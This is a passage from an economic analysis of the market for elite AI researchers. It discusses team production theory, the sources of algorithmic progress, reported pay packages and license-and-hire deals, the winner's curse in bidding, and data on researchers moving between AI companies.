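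More recent theory has not resolved the disagreement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes, without estimating, that tasks within AI research are complements, with an elasticity between 0 and 1. It mentions that computing for experiments could be a strong complement to labour, but leaves this out of the model. The worked example's elasticity of 0.5 is a reasonable illustration, but nobody has established that it holds for AI companies. If labour and computing were good substitutes, a well-staffed company would gain more from 1 per cent more staff than from 1 per cent better use of its chips, and much of the case for paying extra for taste would disappear.

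### Knowledge of failed experiments

An experienced researcher knows which experiments failed, and usually why. Researchers carry much of this knowledge with them but have not written it down, and papers and product announcements mostly describe what worked. Epoch AI says researchers are highly paid partly because they know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run, which it treats as separate from any advantage in talent.

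Suppose a company spends $84 million testing six approaches, each with one of the $14 million experiments that Wallstreetcn described, and only the sixth works. A competitor that hires someone who remembers the five failures can go straight to the sixth approach and save $70 million, even if the new employee contributes nothing else.

Small experiments may not reveal what works at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable changes have modest effects at a small scale and become important only with a lot of computing. They also raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. A researcher who has seen what happens at full scale therefore knows things that a cleverer researcher with fewer chips could not have found out.

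Unlike taste, this knowledge is mostly useful once. Once the new employer learns which approaches failed, it no longer depends on the person who told it. The knowledge also goes out of date, because an approach that failed on last year's model may work on a larger one or with better data. A company that hires mainly for this knowledge gains a head start of perhaps several months.

### Why strong researchers work together

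Michael Kremer's O-ring theory explains why good researchers may be worth more when they work together. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. One faulty part out of thousands was enough. In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. Expected output is:

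E(y) = k<sup>α</sup> × (q<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>2</sub> × … × q<sub>n</sub>) × nB

Here k is capital, such as machines, α is how strongly output depends on capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Because the model multiplies workers' skills, small weaknesses compound. Ten workers who each have a skill of 0.99 preserve about 90 per cent of the product's value, but ten with a skill of 0.95 preserve only 60 per cent.

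The multiplication also makes strong teams willing to pay more for strong people. Suppose a model would be worth $1 billion if nobody made a mistake, and a ten-person team wants to replace a member whose skill is 0.95 with someone at 0.99. If the other nine are also at 0.99, the change adds $37 million to the expected value. If they are at 0.95, it adds only $25 million, because they are more likely to ruin the newcomer's work. The strong team therefore outbids the weaker one, and people of similar skill end up together.

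Kremer's theory predicts that these teams will also get more equipment, since they are less likely to waste it. That fits Zuckerberg's remark that computing power attracts researchers. Kremer also showed that the most skilled people should work on the later stages of production, where a mistake destroys more of others' work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt did the face and hands. In AI, the equivalent late stage is the final training run, which follows months of preparation.

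Large teams build frontier models, which is a reason not to single out stars. Kremer's model supports this objection as much as it supports the high value of each team member. If all ten tasks are essential, losing any one of the ten people makes the product worthless. Each person could then claim credit for the product's entire value, and the claims would add up to ten times that value. A brilliant research lead also cannot rescue a training run if the engineers keep losing data.

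The theory is probably too strict for AI development. Kremer assumes that a company can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones, and that a mistake permanently reduces the product's value. But AI developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model, and ByteDance's spare teams are another safeguard. Such precautions require computing power and extra salaries, so the richest companies are best able to reduce their dependence on any one person.

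### How much progress comes from ideas?

Better algorithms let a developer achieve the same result with less computing. Earlier researchers had estimated that such improvements made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If talented people produced all of that gain, companies would have a very strong reason to compete for them. To test where the gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from small models and measured how much more computing the models needed to reach the same performance.

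Few of the improvements halved the computing requirement on their own. Together, they cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an older design. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicated one another. The combined savings left much of the supposed 22,000-fold gain unaccounted for.

They found much of it by comparing an older design, the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time, with a newer one, the transformer, at different scales. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extended to the computing budgets of 2023, the curves implied a 352-fold saving from the switch to transformers, 3.7-fold from a better balance of data and model size, and 2.6-fold from everything else they could account for, which multiply to about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer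 supplied 72 per cent of that progress, and the transformer and the better balance together supplied 88 per cent.

Part of the gain that people usually credit to ideas thus depends on scale. A developer with few chips would have gained far less from the same inventions. At the smallest budgets, the gain over the whole period would have been perhaps 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware. The richest developers benefit most from each new method, even when someone else invents it.

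The same numbers also support the view that a few people can matter. "Attention Is All You Need," written by eight Google researchers, introduced the transformer, the idea behind most of the measured progress. But because Google published the idea, the paper changed the whole field much more than it improved Google's own position.

All of this relies on a long extrapolation. The models in the scaling tests had at most 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of frontier models, and a different curve for the LSTM would change the totals. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data or anything after 2023, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They cite an estimate that the step to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times as much pre-training compute, so large gains from new ideas did not end with the transformer.

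Smaller ideas can be studied more closely in a public competition whose participants try to train a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Cunningham and Shetty report that 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One of the best contributions was Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which reduced the time by 21 per cent, compared with 4 to 5 per cent for the average record. In proportional terms, Muon supplied only about 7 per cent of the total improvement. Many of the other records used techniques developed elsewhere.

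Muon spread quickly. It appeared in October 2024, and Moonshot AI later used it for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Zhipu adopted it for GLM-4.5, and it is now part of a standard software library. Researchers at different companies read the same papers and work on the same problems, so several may be close to the same discovery. The first to make the discovery brings it forward by some months, and their employer has an advantage until others find or copy it.

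Suppose a new method saves 5 per cent of a $10 billion annual budget for research compute, or $500 million a year. If a rival with a similar budget adopts the method three months later, the company that discovered it gains about $125 million relative to that rival, and from then on both save similar amounts. One such lead is unlikely to change the strategic balance. A researcher who found a method like this every few months might, because the company would move ahead again each time its rivals caught up.

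### When stars leave or die

A star's effect on colleagues is hard to measure because stars choose where they work and tend to choose good places. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) avoided this problem by studying 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' publication rates, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent on average and did not recover. The decline depended more on how close collaborators were to the star's field than on how close they were to the star physically or socially, so Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas.

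For a core team of 50, a 5 to 8 per cent loss would be like losing between two and four more people besides the star. That would hurt the team but fall far short of a collapse. Losing a star may also have a benefit. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the fields of 452 life scientists who died prematurely. Here too, collaborators published less in the star's field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published markedly more. An early draft put the increase at 8 per cent, according to a summary by SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, and the new articles were unusually likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge a leader in the field.

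A company that loses a technical leader might similarly become more open to approaches the leader had discouraged. But a researcher who resigns, unlike one who dies, usually keeps working, often for a competitor, which may gain what the old employer loses.

How much the competitor gains depends on whether the star performs as well after moving. Groysberg and Nanda (2004), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, followed stock analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Star analysts who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. The later journal version found the steepest declines among stars who moved alone or to less capable firms. Stars who moved between equally capable firms did worse for two years, while those who brought teammates or joined a more capable firm showed no significant decline. Groysberg (2011) concluded that organisations often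 make their stars successful, though companies tend to assume the opposite.

Elite AI researchers probably depend on their employers even more than share analysts did in the 1990s, though the comparison is a distant one. The researchers need thousands of chips, software that other people wrote and colleagues who can carry out their ideas. A researcher who moves alone from a rich developer to a start-up with little computing power resembles the analysts whose performance fell most. One who takes a team to a company with more chips resembles those who did as well as before. A company that hires a single star should therefore expect less than the star's record implies, possibly for years, unless it is better equipped than the company the star left.

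## What do companies pay for elite researchers?

In 2025 a top engineer at a large technology company earned about $542,000 a year, roughly half in salary and half in shares, according to data from the pay tracker Comprehensive.io cited by Reuters. Sources told Reuters that top researchers at OpenAI regularly received more than $10 million a year, and that Google DeepMind had offered some people $20 million.

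### What a pay package contains

Salary accounts for little of that difference. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who run Anthropic, drew salaries of $654,167 each in 2025 and now draw $1.4 million each, according to *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). Most of the rest comes in shares, either as stock options or as restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of whole shares that employees receive as the units vest.

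Suppose a researcher receives 10,000 RSUs and 10,000 options to buy shares at the current price of $50. If the price rises to $80, her options are worth $300,000 and her RSUs $800,000. If it falls to $40, she has no reason to use the options, but the RSUs are still worth $400,000.

A signing bonus often replaces the unvested shares that a recruit gives up by leaving their old employer, which is one reason bonuses grow as rivals' share prices rise. Meta's offers in 2025 covered these losses and also included far more cash than usual, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

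Employers respond to rival offers with retention grants. When a few OpenAI researchers showed interest in joining Ilya Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI offered them bonuses of $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more, two people told Reuters. Some had to stay only a year to collect the whole bonus. In August 2025, OpenAI also gave its research and engineering teams one-time bonuses, worth several million dollars for some employees, according to CTech.

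Companies have also changed their vesting schedules. Many let no shares vest during an employee's first months, so anyone who leaves early gets none. OpenAI cut this period from twelve months to six in 2025 and abolished it at the end of that year. This makes joining less risky for new recruits, but it also lets them leave sooner with some shares.

Employees who hold shares in a private company need a buyer to turn them into cash, so OpenAI and Anthropic arrange for investors to buy employees' shares. Staff at the two companies had cashed out $14 billion this way by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

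Some of the most valuable terms in an offer, such as a promise of computing power, involve no money for the researcher. Such a promise helped OpenAI recruit Noam Brown, who had a better-paid offer elsewhere. It can cost the employer more than a signing bonus. At $2 an hour per chip, renting 5,000 chips for a year costs about $88 million. But these promises are hard to enforce. In 2023 OpenAI promised a safety team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, and people familiar with the team later told Fortune that the team never got that much.

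### The largest reported offers

Companies rarely publish what they offer a researcher, so most of the famous figures come from people who would not give their names.

| Recipient | Package | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch, from Meta | $1 billion, or up to $1.5 billion, over at least six years | Unnamed sources; Meta disputes it, and Tulloch refused the offer |
| Top recruits to Meta's new laboratory | Up to $300 million over four years | Press reports |
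| Matt Deitke, from Meta | About $250 million over four years | Unnamed sources |
| Dario and Daniela Amodei, from Anthropic | About 2.9 million RSUs and 1.4 million options each, granted in 2026 | Confirmed in Anthropic's filing |
| Ruoming Pang, from Meta | Hundreds of millions of dollars over several years | Press report |
| Alexandr Wang, from Meta | $100–150 million in shares over five years, plus salary and bonuses | Alleged leaked documents |
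| Researchers at rival companies, from Meta | Signing bonuses of up to $100 million | Rivals' executives vouch for the offers; Meta disputes the description |
| Top researchers, from Google DeepMind | $20 million a year | Unnamed sources; Google declined to comment |

The best-documented packages of this size went to two founders. At the offering price of $83 a share, the restricted stock units that Anthropic granted each of them in 2026 would be worth about $244 million. They will receive the shares over several years if they stay.

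In June 2025, Sam Altman said publicly that Meta had offered $100 million bonuses to his staff at OpenAI. 宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the dispute that followed. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the offers were real and rather cheap compared with the value a company creates. Meta denied that anyone had received such a signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. Lucas Beyer, whom Meta had just hired from OpenAI with two colleagues, also denied that the three had received one.

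Both sides may be right, because a package of salary, bonuses and shares can add up to $100 million over four years even if the recruit gets only a small part of it on joining. Altman was also trying to keep his own staff, and had little reason to describe a competitor's offers precisely. There is good evidence of nine-figure offers, but not of nine-figure signing bonuses.

Tulloch was a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab when Mark Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*, the package Meta offered him, which he turned down, would have reached $1.5 billion only with top bonuses and extraordinary growth in Meta's share price. Meta's spokesman called this description of the offer "inaccurate and ridiculous".

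Tulloch did join Meta in October 2025, but neither side disclosed the terms, according to NewsNation's *Meta hires AI researcher after earlier $1.5B offer was rejected, disputed*. In September 2026, Albergotti (2026) first reported, in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, that he was leaving again after waiting for Meta to launch its Muse models. Later coverage treated the disputed offer as his actual pay. For example, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a researcher whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and who left after a year. Even if Tulloch had accepted $1 billion, spread evenly over six years, he would have earned about $150 million for eleven months' work.

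Chinese pay is lower and also hard to verify. A headhunter quoted by 宁 put the annual pay of the most sought-after new PhD graduates at 8 to 9 million yuan (a little over $1 million). The companies have not confirmed such offers.

### What an ordinary employee receives

OpenAI's share pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000. That was about 34 times what major technology companies typically paid before they listed on a stock exchange, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. Quartz notes that the figure comes from projections OpenAI showed to investors, so it is unaudited, but it does fit the company's accounts. The Decoder gives share pay as 46.2 per cent of revenue, and Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses*, reports revenue of $13.07 billion. Together these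 imply about $6 billion in share pay, or $1.5 million for each of 4,000 people.

A few very large packages can't explain that average. If 50 of the 4,000 employees had each received $20 million, they would have received $1 billion of the $6 billion, and everyone else would still have averaged almost $1.3 million.

*Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded $1.1 billion of share-based pay in the third quarter of 2026 and had 5,300 employees at the end of it. That is about $208,000 per employee for the quarter, or $830,000 a year. With salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, an average employee cost the company about $1.3 million a year. The true averages are probably slightly higher, because Anthropic was growing quickly and had fewer employees earlier in the quarter.

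OpenAI's average is higher, but its employees did not necessarily do better. A company normally records a share grant at its value on the day of the grant, so any later rise in value goes to the employee without being recorded as pay. Anthropic's value rose so much before its listing that many older grants will be worth several times their recorded value.

The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary are a formal company filing, unlike the investor projections. The subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025, in sales as well as research. Based on the figures in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026), they earned an average of about £794,000 in salary and £1.5 million in shares. Total staff costs were more than four times those of 2024.

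A typical package at a leading American start-up is worth one or two million dollars a year. A top researcher may get ten times that, and very few people get the packages that make headlines. All of these packages are worth far less than a successful founder's stake. Each of Anthropic's seven founders, for example, holds between 231 and 244 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price.

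### Hiring the team and licensing its technology

A large company that wants to hire a whole team from a start-up can make a license-and-hire deal. The start-up licenses its technology to the buyer and nearly always remains free to license it to others. Its founders and the researchers the buyer has chosen resign and join the buyer. The start-up agrees not to contest the hiring, uses the licence fee to pay its shareholders, and carries on with the remaining staff under a new chief executive.

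Google's deal with Character.AI in August 2024 followed this pattern. Character.AI, which Noam Shazeer had founded with Daniel De Freitas, ran an app that let people chat with invented characters. Google paid a reported $2.7 billion, received a licence to Character.AI's language models, and hired both founders and about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees.

Character.AI's investors received about $88 a share, which valued the company at $2.5 billion, two and a half times its valuation in its 2023 funding round. Shazeer reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake. About 100 people stayed at the company, which kept its app and users. Its top lawyer became interim chief executive, and within months the company stopped training large language models because of the cost.

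Nobody outside the deal knows how much of Google's $2.7 billion payment was for the technology. Google could already build such models, so it probably valued the people more. If the whole payment was for the people, Google paid about $90 million for each of the 30, compared with nearly $15 million for each member of Geoffrey Hinton's company in 2012. But the average means little because Google mainly wanted Shazeer.

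A merger would have brought Google the same people, but a large merger in the United States has to wait for antitrust review, whereas job offers and a licence can take effect within days. Regulators have since examined several of these deals. In these deals, the buyer can also choose whom to employ and try to leave the start-up's debts and legal disputes behind, but families who sued Character.AI over harm to teenagers also sued Google.

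| Deal | Reported price | People hired | Technology licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of about 70 staff | Language models |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | David Luan, other founders and much of the staff | Models and software for AI agents, some data |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 staff | Language models |
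| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 staff | Programming tools |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $20 billion | Jonathan Ross, Sunny Madra and most of the staff | Chip designs for running AI models |
| Google and Hume AI, January 2026 | Undisclosed | Alan Cowen and about seven engineers | Voice technology |

Groq is the exception, because it designed chips and Nvidia had an obvious use for its technology. In the Inflection deal, the clearest example of what such a price covers, the total reportedly consisted of about $620 million for the licence and $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring.

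These deals can be hard on the people who stay. Employees of a start-up often accept lower salaries in the hope that a sale will make their shares valuable, but in a license-and-hire deal the acquiring company doesn't have to buy those shares. At Windsurf, about half of the $2.4 billion reportedly went to investors and half to the people who joined Google, who received about $30 million each on average. About 250 others stayed at Windsurf, which had just lost its chief executive. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy what remained of the company and to let all the employees' shares vest immediately. Without a second buyer, many of those employees might have received very little.

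### Pay compared with spending on computing

Google plans capital spending of about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and their equipment. The reported price of the Character.AI deal would cover less than five days of that spending, and a researcher on $20 million a year costs about 0.01 per cent of that budget. The four largest cloud companies together plan to spend more than $700 billion, by 宁's count.

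This comparison understates how large the older deals were relative to spending at the time. The Character.AI deal equalled 5 per cent of Google's 2024 capital spending, which was about $52.5 billion. The comparison is also inexact because capital spending buys equipment that lasts for years and mostly serves customers, whereas a salary pays for one year's work.

*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* argues that a company spending tens of billions on data centres may as well spend a small percentage of that on people. But pay for the whole staff is a substantial share of spending. OpenAI's $6 billion of share pay would be nearly 18 per cent of its total 2025 costs of $34 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel and $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first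 half of 2026, or more than a dollar on people for every three on computing and infrastructure.

Spending on computing is likely to grow relative to pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments over the coming years at roughly $800 billion. The company's personnel costs have also fallen as a share of revenue, from more than 200 per cent in 2023 to about 15 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, because revenue grew even faster than pay.

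Paying researchers in shares uses little cash, but it shrinks existing investors' percentage stakes. If a company issues new shares equal to 5 per cent of its existing shares, a 10 per cent stake falls to about 9.5 per cent. Investors accept this while the company's value is rising quickly.

A company can better judge whether a researcher is worth the money by working out how much they would have to improve its use of research compute to cover their pay. These ratios show only whether it can afford them. On a research budget of $10 billion a year, someone paid $20 million a year breaks even by making that budget 0.2 per cent more productive, which seems modest. Deitke's reported package, at about $62 million a year, would require a 0.6 per cent improvement. At $1.5 billion over six years, Tulloch would have had to deliver a 2.5 per cent improvement every year, and more if others could have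 done part of the same work.

The Character.AI deal needed a larger productivity gain to justify its price. If its benefits had ended when Shazeer left after about two years, Google would have paid $1.35 billion a year, and the group would have had to make the same $10 billion budget more than 13 per cent more productive. One major discovery could do that, and so could a long run of smaller ones. Some of the benefits will have outlasted his stay, so the real threshold is lower.

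### Do the highest bidders overpay?

All these calculations depend on an estimate of the researcher's contribution that nobody can check in advance. When several companies bid on such estimates, the most optimistic company tends to win and to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at an American oil company, described it in *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (1971) to explain why oil companies had earned poor returns on drilling rights won at auction.

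Suppose a researcher would be worth $100 million to any company, but each company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $50 million and $150 million. Every company bids up to its own estimate, and the auction ends when the second most optimistic one gives up. With n bidders, the average price in millions of dollars is:

price = 50 + 100 × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

With two bidders, the winner pays $83 million on average, which is less than the researcher is worth. The average price rises to exactly $100 million with three bidders, $117 million with five and $132 million with ten, although the researcher is no better. A careful company therefore bids below its own estimate of the researcher's value, and further below it when there are more rivals.

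The model assumes that a researcher is worth the same to every bidder. In the assignment model, the company with the largest computing budget can outbid everyone without making a mistake. AI companies' budgets differ greatly, so some apparent overbidding probably reflects real differences in what a researcher is worth to each company. Researchers also do not always take the highest offer, so the company that most overestimates a researcher's value is less likely to win.

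A researcher's current employer is the best judge of their ability because it has watched them work. If it refuses to match an outside offer, the outside company should worry that it has overestimated the researcher. Apple declined to make a counteroffer when Meta recruited Ruoming Pang, who had run Apple's AI models, but Apple also planned to spend far less on AI than Meta and may have had less use for him. OpenAI offered some of its own researchers more than $20 million to stay. Because OpenAI knew their work well, its offers are good evidence that eight-figure pay is not just a mistake by outside companies.

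Professional sport offers some evidence on how well experienced buyers judge talent. *The Loser's Curse* (Massey and Thaler, 2013) studied the annual draft in American football, in which teams take turns choosing new players and can trade their turns. It found that teams gave up far too much for early picks, despite having years of results to learn from. A player turned out better than the next one chosen for the same playing position only slightly more than half the time. AI companies have much less evidence about a researcher than football teams have about a player.

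Companies can also lose money without misjudging anybody. 宁 argues that buyers base their bids on what they would lose if a rival got the person. Suppose a researcher would add $50 million to the value of whichever of two companies hired them, and would cost the other $30 million by strengthening its competitor. Each company should be willing to pay up to $80 million. The winner then pays $80 million for a gain of $50 million and ends up $30 million worse off, the same as the loser. Both bids were sensible, and the researcher collects the money that the two companies would have saved by not competing.

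Ordinary share grants limit the damage from overestimating a researcher's value, because the company stops paying when the researcher leaves. Large signing bonuses offer less protection, and license-and-hire deals offer the least, since most of the price goes to shareholders who owe the buyer no further work. Eight-figure annual pay is easy to justify at current computing budgets. The case for paying hundreds of millions or billions in advance is much weaker, and depends on a few people producing very large improvements before they leave or competitors catch up.

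Even sensible bids depend on companies' ability to keep spending. 宁 expects downward pressure on pay if growth in capital spending reverses and borrowing becomes harder, and notes that Amazon's capital spending is about to exceed the cash its business generates.

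## Where do researchers move, and why?

In recent years, researchers have been leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Nobody keeps an official record of these moves, so data firms infer them from LinkedIn profiles and other public information. Their results depend heavily on whom they count and how fast each AI company is growing.

### Arrivals and departures

Nolan reported the most recent figures, from Zeki Data, in August 2026. Using its count of 20,900 research and engineering staff, Zeki calculated the ratio of people joining to people leaving at several companies over a given period. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic.

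DeepMind is therefore still growing, though it has changed a lot since it boasted that nobody ever left (Fortune, 2026). Its ratio is hard to compare with the other companies' ratios because it covers single quarters and theirs cover 2025. A single quarter can also be unusual, and several of DeepMind's best-known people left in the summer of 2026.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said that far more leavers than usual were starting their own companies and bringing friends along.

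DeepMind has lost the most hiring share in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where it made 49 per cent of the research and advanced-engineering hires in 2022–23 and 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. It could have hired as many people as before and still lost share, because competitors such as Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI were expanding.

Zeki also found that specialists in language models and systems that handle images or sound made up 19.2 per cent of the people who left DeepMind in the past year, but only 15.6 per cent of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, but if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. It may well have lost experience, but these percentages do not show that it has fewer people working on language models.

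Zeki's group is also much larger than the one chief executives compete for. If there are about 500 elite researchers, they make up only around 2 per cent of Zeki's group. A company can hire two people for every one it loses and still be worse off if the person who leaves was more valuable than both new hires together.

### How growth raises the ratio

A fast-growing company has a high ratio of hires to departures even if its employees are no more loyal than anyone else's. Suppose two companies each lose 10 per cent of their staff in a year. One grows by 10 per cent, so it hires the equivalent of 20 per cent of its original staff and has a ratio of 2. The other doubles in size, so it hires 110 per cent and has a ratio of 11.

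The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many people leave. Let d be the share of the original staff that departs in a year and R the arrivals-to-departures ratio. The company then hires R × d, so its headcount grows by g = R × d − d. Rearranged, this is:

d = g/(R − 1)

Zeki's growth rates are annual averages since 2022. They give these results:

| Company | Ratio in 2025 | Yearly headcount growth | Implied yearly departures |
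|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 1.52/21 = 7% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 0.97/4.7 = 21% |

These departure rates are only illustrative, because they combine one year's ratio with average growth over several years. They also divide departures by headcount at the start of the year, although both companies at least roughly doubled in size that year. Measured against average headcount, the rates would be about 4 per cent for Anthropic and 14 per cent for OpenAI.

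OpenAI's staff still look about three times as likely to leave, but that difference is much smaller than the ratios of 22 and 5.7 would imply if they measured loyalty. If Anthropic's growth slowed to DeepMind's 27 per cent a year and its departure rate stayed the same, its ratio would fall from 22 to less than 5.

Growth also lowers the departure rate. At a growth rate of 152 per cent a year, at least 60 per cent of Anthropic's staff at the end of a year joined during that year. People seldom resign from a job they have just started, especially when most of their shares have yet to vest.

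DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures could have fallen from 12 to 2 because its departure rate rose, because its growth slowed, or both. If it grew by 27 per cent a year throughout, its departure rate rose from about 2.5 per cent to 27 per cent. If the departure rate stayed at 2.5 per cent, growth must have slowed to 2.5 per cent. Both rates probably changed, but working out by how much would require DeepMind's growth figures for each year.

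### SignalFire's older figures

Before Zeki's analysis, the best-known retention figures came from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles. Among people hired at least two years earlier, SignalFire (2025) found that 80 per cent at Anthropic were still at the company at the end of their second year, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Fortune (2025) described the same figures as covering employees hired over the last two years. High retention would be much easier to achieve on that measure, since it would include people who had joined the month before.

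SignalFire's rates cover employees in general, and Meta's covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list its AI division separately. Anthropic's rate is also based on very few people. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, put its headcount at 85 at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year, so probably 100 to 200 people had joined by the spring of 2023. In a group of 150, Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is three people. Its lead over OpenAI is about 20, which is harder to explain by chance.

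Anthropic's two-year retention rate of 80 per cent means it lost about 11 per cent of the group each year, while OpenAI's rate of 67 per cent means it lost about 18 per cent, close to the 21 per cent implied by Zeki's data. The two sources cover different people and years, but both suggest that OpenAI's employees were much more likely to leave than Anthropic's.

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire did not say whether it had adjusted these ratios for company size, which can distort them. In 2023 OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300. If 2 per cent of each company's staff had moved to the other, 15 people would have gone to Anthropic and six to OpenAI, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1 from the difference in size alone. Dividing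 8 by 2.6 leaves Anthropic ahead by about 3 to 1.

A company 11 times Anthropic's size would lose 11 people to Anthropic for every one it hired from there, even if employees at both companies were equally keen to switch. SignalFire acknowledged that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving staff explained part of the imbalance. Both ratios are also out of date, because Anthropic has since grown from a few hundred employees to more than 5,000.

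The ratio of hires to departures also depends on which job titles a study counts. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were adding engineers two to three times as fast as they were losing them. That is close to Zeki's figure for Meta but far below its 22 for Anthropic. SignalFire counted software, infrastructure and data engineers as well as machine-learning engineers, whereas Zeki concentrated on research and advanced engineering.

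SignalFire (2026) reported that about 9 per cent of engineers at a group of large technology companies leave each year, but it did not update the retention rates or the flows between companies. Anthropic's losses, estimated above at 7 to 11 per cent, are close to that rate, and OpenAI's are about twice as high. Anthropic's retention is therefore impressive mainly because competitors try so hard to hire its staff.

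### Success attracts researchers

A longer data series suggests that companies that have hired many AI workers find it easier to hire more. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps job moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. It counts a move as AI-related if the title or description of the job the person left contains at least one of 213 AI terms. The top tenth of recruiting companies received 55.8 per cent of these moves in 2010 and 73 per cent in 2022.

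Li and colleagues also estimated how a company's past hiring affected its future hiring. In their model, a company that has already hired k people attracts new hires in proportion to k<sup>α</sup>. For AI workers in the United States, α was 1.046, so a company with ten times as many past hires could expect about 11 times as many new ones. For other workers, α was 0.965, so it could expect about nine times as many.

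The leading companies for AI workers changed often. The study ranked companies with PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it hires from other companies with high scores. In the United States, 72.6 per cent of the companies in the top tenth for AI workers were still in that group a year later, compared with 90.5 per cent for other workers.

Companies that rose sharply in this ranking were later worth about 10 per cent more than similar companies that did not. However, their earnings did not clearly improve, and Li and colleagues note that better business prospects may have attracted both researchers and investors. The result is therefore weak evidence that hiring the right people raises a company's value.

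The study covers a far wider group than elite researchers and leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed. It stops in 2022 because records of job moves are less complete after that. The years since still fit its pattern, in which a few employers attract a large share of the people, but an established leader can lose its position to a company that had hardly any employees a few years earlier.

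### Why researchers change employers

Most evidence on motives comes from anonymous interviews. Researchers who leave for money have little reason to say so, and the colleagues who stay may know only some of the reasons. It therefore helps to compare the reasons researchers give with where they go.

Current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan mentioned pre-IPO equity, large cash offers from competitors such as Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and low morale.

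Money may matter more now because some researchers doubt that their high pay will last. According to Axios, they worry that AI systems will do more of the work of improving models and leave them with less bargaining power. A financial adviser to newly rich technology workers said that even very successful clients often ask what will happen if their careers become less lucrative. An exceptional offer may make up most of the lifetime earnings of someone who expects only three more years of high pay, while it is a small part for someone who expects 20.

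Cash alone predicts researchers' destinations poorly. Meta was famous for its cash offers, but more of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic than to Meta. Pre-IPO equity predicts them better, since both Anthropic and OpenAI could offer it that year. But the two companies together hired only 39 per cent of those who left DeepMind, so equity can explain only part of the movement.

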